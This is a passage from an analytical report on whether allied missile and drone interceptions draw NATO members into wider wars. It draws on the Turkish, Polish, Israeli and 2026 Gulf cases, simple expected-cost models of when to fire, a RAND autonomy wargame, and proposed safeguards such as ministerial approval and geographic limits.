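|---|---|---|---|
| Who fired | Turkish F-16 | Polish and Dutch jets | US destroyers in the first three intercepts |
| On whose authority | Turkey's | SACEUR's for the Dutch jets | NATO's, by its own account |
| When allies met | Same day, afterwards | Same day, afterwards | Next day |
| Formal request | None under Article 4 or 5 | Article 4 | None under Article 4 or 5 |
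| What followed | Russian sanctions on Turkey, new missiles in Syria | Eastern Sentry | Higher alert across NATO, a Patriot for Malatya |

No shot in the three cases created a legal duty to fight or led to a wider allied war. The evidence is strongest for operational involvement, since allies took on new military tasks after the shots over Poland and Turkey. There was political pressure in 2026, but much of it came from the American decision to attack Iran. The evidence is weakest that an enemy will hold the whole alliance responsible for one member's shot. In 2015 Russia mostly punished the state that had fired, and neither Russia in 2025 nor Iran in 2026 is known to have struck an ally in revenge for an interception.

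However, three cases cannot rule out a serious risk. If each were an independent trial with the same chance of causing a wider war, that chance could be as high as 63 per cent and still be compatible, at the 95 per cent confidence level, with no wider war in three trials. Counting the four missiles separately would lower the upper limit to 39 per cent, but they were part of one war and hardly independent.

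Conditions in these cases were also unusually favourable to restraint. The drones and missiles were uncrewed, so their destruction left no dead pilots to avenge. Shooting down the one crewed target drew the harshest response, though Russia limited it. The governments involved also wanted restraint. Turkey asked for calm in 2026, and Russia and Iran both denied having meant to attack. A government that wanted to fight could have used the same events as a reason.

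Exposed members also have a reason to want premise 3 to be true. If Moscow believes all the allies support a Polish shot, it has more reason not to retaliate against Poland. The Council encourages that belief when it expresses solidarity after an incident. If deterrence fails, less exposed members share the consequences, because the same statements give an adversary grounds to blame them. Governments therefore can't expect the full deterrent value of acting together while assuring voters that only the state that fired will be held responsible.

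### Why allies disagree about when to fire

A simple calculation shows how two sensible governments can reach opposite conclusions about the same object. Let p be the probability that the object is attacking. Let H be the cost of a hit if the defenders hold fire and the attack is real, and W the cost of a wrong shot. Holding fire has an expected cost of pH. If the interceptor always works, firing has an expected cost of (1 − p)W. Firing is the cheaper choice when:

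p > W/(H + W)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that both governments rate the harm of a wrong shot at 50. An exposed ally, whose town might be the target, rates the harm of a hit at 100, so its threshold is 50/150, or 0.33. A distant ally rates the harm of a hit at 10, so its threshold is 50/60, or 0.83.

If the radar picture suggests a 60 per cent chance of attack, the exposed ally expects to lose 60 if it holds fire and 20 if it fires, so it wants to shoot. The distant ally expects to lose 6 if it holds fire and 20 if it fires, so it wants to wait. They disagree even though both have read the radar and applied the formula correctly. Better sensors would help by moving the probability closer to 0 or 1, where the two governments agree.

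The threshold depends only on the ratio of W to H. If the distant ally also bore only a tenth of the harm from a wrong shot, its W would be 5 and its threshold 5/15, or 0.33 again, so the two allies would want the same rule. They disagree in this example because the distant ally expects to share fully in the blame for a wrong shot but only slightly in the damage from a hit, as premise 3 describes. A distant government should accept a more permissive rule if it comes to believe that adversaries blame only the state that fires, and has reason to be stricter if it sees NATO claim every shot as its own.

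The harm from a wrong shot also varies with the target. The figures below are also invented and keep the harm from a hit at 100 for the exposed ally and 10 for the distant one.

| Target | Cost of a wrong shot | Exposed ally's threshold | Distant ally's threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ballistic missile | 1 | 0.01 | 0.09 |
| Drone | 5 | 0.05 | 0.33 |
| Unidentified aircraft | 50 | 0.33 | 0.83 |
| Crewed military jet | 200 | 0.67 | 0.95 |

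When a ballistic missile is confirmed to be heading towards an ally, the probability of attack is well above both thresholds. That may be why the intercepts of March 2026 caused so little argument inside NATO. The drones over Poland were a harder case, but most governments could still accept a shot. With a crewed jet, the distant ally wants to be almost certain of an attack, and by the time it is, the jet may have released its weapons.

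If interceptors sometimes miss, the thresholds rise slightly, because firing prevents less of the expected harm from a hit. For an interceptor that works 80 per cent of the time, the formula becomes p > W/(0.8H + W). For the unidentified aircraft, the exposed ally's threshold rises from 0.33 to 0.38 and the distant ally's from 0.83 to 0.86, so the gap between them barely changes.

A joint commander who needs one rule cannot satisfy both governments. If the rule permits fire at 0.33, the distant ally has to accept shots it would have refused. If consensus produces a threshold of 0.83, the exposed ally has to let through objects that are more likely than not to be attacking. Lungescu noted that not all allies interpret the existing rules as expansively as Poland does, so allies can still disagree about when to fire after approving the same text. This disagreement would matter most for a crewed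 aircraft. The allies did not have to resolve it in September 2025, because NATO judged that the MiG-31s over Estonia posed no immediate threat, which would have put them below both thresholds.

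## Whether interception limits or widens a conflict

The entrapment argument's fourth premise is that one member's shot draws the other members into fighting they would have declined. Supporters of missile defence expect the opposite, because an attack that kills nobody gives the victim less reason to retaliate and its allies less reason to join in. The defence of Israel in April 2024 tests both claims. Israel and Iran were already attacking each other, and four other states fired in Israel's defence.

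### Fewer dead, less pressure

The argument that interception limits a conflict draws heavily on Israel's experience with Iron Dome, the short-range rocket defence it has used since 2011. The Strategy Bridge's *The Strategic Implications of Effective Population Defense Against Ballistic Missiles* argues that before Iron Dome, with its towns exposed to rockets and ceasefires soon breaking down, Israel could respond only by escalating. Bermant (2026), in *Why Missile Defense Now Raises the Risk of War*, credits Iron Dome with removing the need for a ground offensive in Gaza in 2012. Lawfare's *Missile Defense in the Israel-Hamas War* also argues that missile defence may prevent a broader war.

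The argument doesn't require perfect defences. Suppose each missile that lands has a 2 per cent chance of killing so many people that the government feels bound to go to war. If 60 land, the chance of at least one such disaster is 70 per cent. If defences let only ten through, it falls to 18 per cent.

Missile defence removes only some of the reasons for fighting, however. Israel sent ground troops into Gaza in July 2014 even though Iron Dome was stopping about nine in ten of the rockets that threatened populated areas. One stated aim was to destroy tunnels under the border, which interceptors could not do.

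### The night of 13 April 2024

On 1 April 2024 Israel bombed an Iranian diplomatic mission in Damascus, killing seven Revolutionary Guards officers, including three generals. Iran retaliated overnight on 13–14 April with its first direct attack on Israel from Iranian soil. According to the United States Institute of Peace, the attack involved 170 drones, at least 30 cruise missiles and more than 120 ballistic missiles. JNS's *White House shocked at scale of Iranian aerial attack*, which relays a Wall Street Journal account, reports that Iran timed three waves to arrive together. American personnel had secretly travelled to Tel Aviv beforehand to work on a missile defence centre with the Israelis.

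The Israeli military said that the defenders had stopped 99 per cent of the weapons. *Can the Iron Dome Be Transmuted into a Golden Dome?* (Fetter and Wright, 2025) gives a lower figure for the ballistic missiles. American officials had said that about half of these failed on their own, which left 50 to 70 threatening Israel. Nine or ten hit, so the defences stopped 80 to 87 per cent of those. Of the missiles stopped, two American destroyers shot down four to six, and Israeli interceptors shot down most of the rest. Aircraft from Israel, the United States, Britain, France and Jordan shot down essentially all the drones.

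Fetter and Wright attribute the light damage mainly to causes other than interception. Iran aimed at two air bases and an intelligence site away from densely populated areas, and its missiles carried conventional warheads and probably missed by about a kilometre on average. Interception was therefore only part of the reason for any restraint that followed.

President Biden telephoned the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, that night and told him, "You got a win. Take the win," according to Axios' *Scoop* (2024). He added that the United States would neither join nor support an attack on Iran. His defence secretary, Lloyd Austin, asked Israel to give notice before any response. Two days later the secretary of state, Antony Blinken, repeated that Washington was "committed to Israel's defense", as USIP's *U.S.: Iran's Unprecedented Attack on Israel* records. Washington thus promised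 to keep shooting down Iranian missiles even though it would not help Israel retaliate.

Israel's leaders insisted on responding, but its military spokesman, Daniel Hagari, said that because of the successful defence "we now have many options for how and when to act". On 19 April Israel carried out a small strike on an air defence battery's radar near Isfahan, in central Iran. Israel did not publicly claim the strike, Iran played it down, and the exchange stopped there.

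The April 2024 interceptions therefore count against premise 4. Four governments fired at Iranian weapons to protect Israel, and none joined its retaliation. The case also fits the restraint argument, though less conclusively. An analyst quoted by Fetter and Wright thought that serious damage would have pushed Israel into a heavier response and perhaps a wider war. That is plausible, but American pressure could also explain why Israel's strike was small.

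### Three larger exchanges

The calm lasted less than six months. On 1 October 2024 Iran fired 181 ballistic missiles at Israel after Israeli strikes in Lebanon killed Hassan Nasrallah, leader of the Iranian-backed armed group Hezbollah. Israel responded on 26 October by bombing Iranian air defences and missile factories. In June 2025 Israel attacked Iran's nuclear and missile programmes, starting a 12-day war, and in February 2026 it attacked Iran again, together with the United States.

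| | April 2024 | October 2024 | June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ballistic missiles left after launch failures | 50–70 | About 165 | Not estimated here |
| Share of engaged missiles stopped | 80–87% | At most 80–86%, around Tel Aviv | 86%, by Israel's count |
| Harm in Israel | Minor damage to an air base | Few serious injuries, about $50 million in insurance claims | At least 33 dead, more than 3,500 wounded |

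Iran evidently did not conclude from April that attacking was pointless. In October it left out the slow drones and used more of its newer missiles, so roughly two and a half to three times as many ballistic missiles flew towards Israel. At least 32 struck Nevatim air base, compared with four or five in April. Fetter and Wright suggest that the defenders may have let many of these through to save interceptors for cities. *From Iron to Gold* (2026), a conference paper on space-based interceptors, notes that researchers have paid less attention to how adversaries respond directly to missile defences than to arms races and deterrence.

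Bermant accepts that missile defence encouraged restraint in 2012 and April 2024, but argues that by June 2025 it was encouraging risk-taking. Israel had destroyed much of Iran's air defence and believed that its missile defences would keep civilian casualties manageable. Such a belief can change the decision to attack. If an enemy will respond with 100 missiles and each one that lands does one unit of harm, the attacker expects 100 units of harm without missile defence and 14 with a defence that stops 86 per cent of them. An attack worth 30 units to the attacker would therefore be worthwhile only with the defence.

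The calculation is very sensitive to overconfidence. A leader who believed the 99 per cent figure from April 2024 would expect one missile in 100 to land, when the real number might be 14. Israel's shield probably performed about as well against ballistic missiles in 2025 as in 2024, though Bermant thinks it did much worse. The 2024 figure looks better because it included drones and, Fetter and Wright suggest, missiles that had failed by themselves.

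Bermant's evidence does not show how much the shield influenced Netanyahu's decision. Iran's weakened air defences and its nuclear programme gave Israel reasons to attack then, with or without the shield. But if Bermant is even partly right, allies face a different kind of entrapment from the one in premise 4. By supplying interceptors and ships, they make it less risky for the protected state to start a fight, and then have to defend it against retaliation.

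The United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites on 22 June 2025, after days of helping to defend Israel by intercepting Iranian missiles, and it joined the 2026 war on the first day. The order of events in 2025 fits premise 4, but the bombing was a presidential decision about Iran's nuclear programme, and the interceptions did not require it. Britain, France and Jordan had also fired at incoming Iranian weapons in April 2024, and none of them joined the 2025 bombing.

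### Opinion behind a shield

If interception reduces pressure to retaliate, people whom a shield protects should be less eager for war. The best evidence points the other way. Singer (2024), in *Public Opinion and National Security*, compared Israelis' views during the 2014 Gaza war with the number of air raid sirens in their area. Six Israeli civilians died in that war, so most people who heard a siren suffered no physical harm. Among Jewish Israelis, exposure to 50 sirens went with:

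- a 32 per cent higher predicted probability of supporting a limited ground operation,
- a 25 per cent higher probability of supporting one to topple Hamas, and
- a 21 per cent lower probability of supporting an immediate ceasefire.

Arab Israelis favoured conciliatory policies however many sirens they heard.

Singer argues that an alarm causes harm even when the rocket never lands, because people do not know whether it will and because the sound revives earlier trauma. This would limit how much interception can encourage restraint, since a government that stopped every missile might still face voters angry after a night in a shelter.

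The study compares people at one moment, so it cannot prove that sirens changed anyone's mind. People near Gaza heard more of them and may have held different views beforehand. The study also compares people who heard more sirens with people who heard fewer, but the question for missile defence is whether the same attack would have made people even more hawkish if the rockets had landed. A survey experiment could test that by describing the same attack to everyone and randomly varying how many missiles got through and how many people died.

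Jewish Insider's *Vast majority of Israelis support the war against Iran, while most Americans* (2026) reports that 82 per cent of Israelis supported the war in a March 2026 poll, taken while Iranian missiles were still falling. Support was 93 per cent among Jewish Israelis and 26 per cent among Arab Israelis. Israelis may have backed the war because missile defence made it bearable or because they saw Iran as a grave threat, and the poll again cannot show which.

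### Machine speed

If Biden's appeal worked, it was because Israel had five days to consider it. Critics of military automation fear that machines will remove such pauses. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes the worry about "flash wars", in which automated systems on both sides react to each other before people understand what is happening. The term comes from the stock market's "flash crash" of 2010.

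The faster each side responds, the more moves fit into a given time. If each side's system responds in ten seconds, five minutes allow 30 moves, but there is time for only one if each response waits three minutes for a minister. The exchange can become a war only if the moves also get larger. If every response is 20 per cent stronger than the last, the tenth is about six times as strong as the original act, whereas the exchange dies out if each response is half as strong as the last.

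An interceptor that destroys a drone normally gives the other side's automated systems nothing to respond to. The risk of widening the conflict is greater if the interceptor hits a crewed aircraft, or if the same software can also order strikes on radars and launchers.

RAND, an American research institute, explored these dynamics in a wargame for *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues. In the scenario, China was the dominant power in its region, the United States, Japan and South Korea were trying to balance it, and all four had artificial intelligence and autonomous weapons. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese think tank, gives this account of the play:

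1. China declared that it would impose its will on the region. The United States launched a cyberattack that cut a Chinese aircraft carrier off from its central decision software, with little effect.
2. Japan and the United States exercised around the Senkaku Islands, which Japan controls and China claims, with their ships' missile defences fully autonomous. China only watched.
3. On its software's advice, China sent a single destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The Americans saw no point in the move, and the blockade failed.
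4. China turned to unrestricted submarine operations and sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship.
5. Japan and the United States sent forces to hunt the submarines. After China shot down their uncrewed aircraft, they sank a crewed Chinese submarine, causing the first deaths.
6. China fired a large missile salvo at the allied fleets. Missile defences did not stop all of it, ships and crews suffered losses, and the fleets withdrew.

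The Americans said that if play had continued, they would have considered attacking Chinese carriers.

RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation, but the moves reported by the foundation support a narrower conclusion about air defence. Automatic missile defence was on from the second move and provoked nothing. The turning point was the sinking of a crewed submarine, which the foundation describes as a decision by Japan and the United States. Wong recalls in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020) that the first human deaths "really raised the temperature".

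Players also changed their systems' autonomy settings to signal resolve. A captain may switch to automatic mode to save seconds, but the adversary may see the change as a threat. If two allies' ships are sailing together, the adversary may take one captain's choice as a signal from both.

RAND judged escalation least likely when people make the decisions and machines are in the line of fire, and most likely when machines decide and people are exposed. A destroyer in automatic mode, with a crew of about 300, falls into the second group. The foundation is less worried about air defence than about offensive weapons because air defence mostly reacts to attacks, although it could still shoot down a civilian aircraft by mistake.

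This game was run once, with one group of players, and there was no comparison game in which the same people faced the crisis without autonomous weapons. Even if such crises escalated only one time in 20, this run might have been that one. The foundation's account records no moves by South Korea, one of the allied sides, so the game provides little evidence about whether a third ally could have stayed out.

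Later games have more players or a clearer comparison, but they test advice rather than interceptors. *Human vs. Machine* (2024) put 107 national security experts through a fictional crisis between the United States and China and compared their choices with those of simulated players run by language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots. War on the Rocks reports a few runs in which language models played crisis games. It suggests that escalation may have come from the objectives set by the game rather than the models' own tendencies, but acknowledges that three cases cannot settle the question. If so, the goals that officials write into automated defences deserve as much scrutiny as the speed of those defences.

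### The defender's sky, a neighbour's sky and the launcher

The risk of widening a war also depends on where the defender acts.

| Where the defender acts | What the adversary loses | What the defender needs to know | Main added risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over its own territory | A weapon that entered without permission | That the object is a threat | Debris and mistaken identity |
| Over a neighbour, with consent | A weapon that might have hit the neighbour | Also whether it would have crossed the border | The adversary treats the defender as a party to the neighbour's war |
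| At the launch site | The launcher and probably its crew | Also where it is and whether it is about to fire | Deaths on the adversary's soil, and retaliation for them |

Poland has argued for the second option since at least 2024. Its foreign minister, Radek Sikorski, told the Financial Times that NATO membership did not relieve a country of its duty to defend its own airspace, and that hitting missiles higher up, over Ukraine, would put fewer Polish civilians at risk. Jens Stoltenberg, then NATO's Secretary General, had already objected in July 2024 that the alliance would not become part of the war, according to Baltic Sentinel. *Russia's aerial incursions in the Baltic* (Martisiute, 2025) reports that Poland has since changed a national law to permit such shots and that Ukraine has given it access to systems that track incoming drones. The remaining obstacle is therefore mostly political.

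The defence of Israel in April 2024 is a useful precedent for Sikorski. By Israel's account, the defenders stopped most of the weapons outside Israeli airspace, and Biden said that night that he had seen no attack on American forces or facilities. So a state can shoot down weapons aimed at another country without becoming the attacker's next target. But that defence lasted one night, whereas Poland might have to fire every week for years. Each interception would also stop a missile aimed at Ukraine, which would give Moscow a military reason, as well as a grievance, for attacking the batteries.

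Striking a launcher is a much bigger step than intercepting its missile. NATO's 2025 policy on air and missile defence aims at four effects: no threat, no launch, no impact and no consequences. Interceptors help prevent impact, while offensive operations can help prevent launch by destroying missiles before an adversary uses them. NATO calls such operations "an integral part" of air and missile defence. The same policy describes ballistic missile defence as "purely defensive". The two statements are compatible if the interceptors and the strike aircraft are separate parts of one plan, but an adversary that sees both being prepared has little reason to treat them differently.

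Supporters of striking launchers argue that a defender who only intercepts will eventually run out of interceptors. Bermant reports that the 12-day war severely depleted Israel's stock, and Fetter and Wright estimate that a single American SM-3 costs $10 million or more. Admiral Rob Bauer, who chaired NATO's Military Committee, said in 2024 that it was smarter to "attack the archer" as well as shoot the arrows. Foreign Policy's *Europe's Dangerous Hesitation on Its Own Air Defense* (2026) argues that a credible threat to strike launchers would strengthen deterrence.

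Martisiute wants NATO to prepare a legal and operational basis for striking launch points, such as Russian-linked ships in the Baltic or bases in Belarus, if there is evidence of an imminent attack. She concedes that a strike might escalate the conflict, that Belarus has a security treaty with Russia and that consensus in the Council would be hard to reach. The legal test she cites permits a first strike only when the danger is "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means and no moment for deliberation". A threat that immediate would leave the Council no time to meet, so the allies would have to delegate the decision to bomb another country, which the 2025 policy does not do, or give up the option.

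Mobile launchers are also hard to find. During the 1991 Gulf War, the coalition diverted up to a third of its planned air missions to hunting Iraqi Scuds, according to Fetter and Wright. A government that fears losing track of a launcher has a reason to strike early, when it is least certain that the launcher will fire.

Japan and South Korea both include strikes on missile launchers or launch sites in their defence plans. In December 2022 the Japanese government decided to acquire "counterstrike" missiles that could reach launch sites abroad. It rules out striking first, but Japanese governments have long held that an attack begins when the enemy starts to carry it out, which may be before the missile is launched. South Korea's "Kill Chain" openly provides for hitting North Korean launchers when an attack appears imminent.

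These plans make shared warnings more sensitive. The three-way link with the United States carries the launch site, which is of little use for sheltering people but very useful to a strike aircraft. South Korea said in 2022 that Japan would need its prior agreement for action seriously affecting security on the Korean peninsula. This demand for a say over an ally's strikes is much stronger than any Seoul has made over Japanese interceptions.

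### What safeguards would have changed

A separate rule for crewed aircraft, such as requiring a minister's approval unless the aircraft is attacking, might have prevented the loss of the Russian Su-24 in 2015, because Turkey's five minutes of warnings left time for a call. In the RAND game, a similar rule for vessels would have forced the allies to stop and think before sinking the submarine. The rule would not have saved the British Tornado in 2003, because Patriot's computer misclassified the jet as a missile. It would also not always be popular with the host country, which could see it as similar to Spain's refusal, noted by Martisiute, to authorise its fighters in Lithuania to fire on Russian aircraft.

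Geographic limits would also have protected the Su-24. An air-to-air missile averaging 700 metres per second needs 14 seconds to cover 10 km. Turkey says the bomber spent 17 seconds in its airspace, so a rule that the target must still be over Turkey when the missile arrived would have left three seconds to decide. Japan's 2023 order, which confined interceptions to Japan and the surrounding high seas, shows that such limits can work. But a rule against firing outside one's own airspace would have kept American, British and French aircraft from defending Israel.

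A ban on automatic retaliation would not have changed any of these cases, since people appear to have decided on every counterattack. It would be useful for keeping those decisions with people as software begins to connect the radar that finds a launch site to the weapon that can hit it. A compulsory pause would also restrict counterattacks that people order. If American forces in the Gulf had waited a day in June 2026 between shooting down Iranian drones and striking Iranian radars, Gulf governments could have objected, and any Iranian attack in the meantime would have been a response to the interception alone.

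Notice to allies matters most before an offensive strike. The Pentagon said that Israel had not notified it of the bombing in Damascus on 1 April 2024. Two weeks later, American crews shot down missiles that Iran fired in response. Notice would have given Washington a chance to object or at least to prepare, but Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin asked for it only after the Iranian attack. Allies can be notified of an interception only afterwards, which helps them avoid contradicting one another in public but gives them no say in the decision to fire.

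Contact with the adversary helped in March 2026. A Turkish diplomatic source told Al-Monitor that Turkey's foreign minister, Hakan Fidan, telephoned his Iranian counterpart on the day of the first intercept over the eastern Mediterranean. The call gave Iran an early chance to treat the launch as something other than an attack on Turkey. In 2015, by contrast, President Putin complained that Turkey had turned to NATO before contacting Moscow. Direct contact can correct a misreading, though it can't stop a government that wants to fight. In the RAND game, the Americans never understood what China's lone destroyer was meant to achieve. RAND expects machines to be worse than people at recognising signals, especially those meant to calm a crisis.
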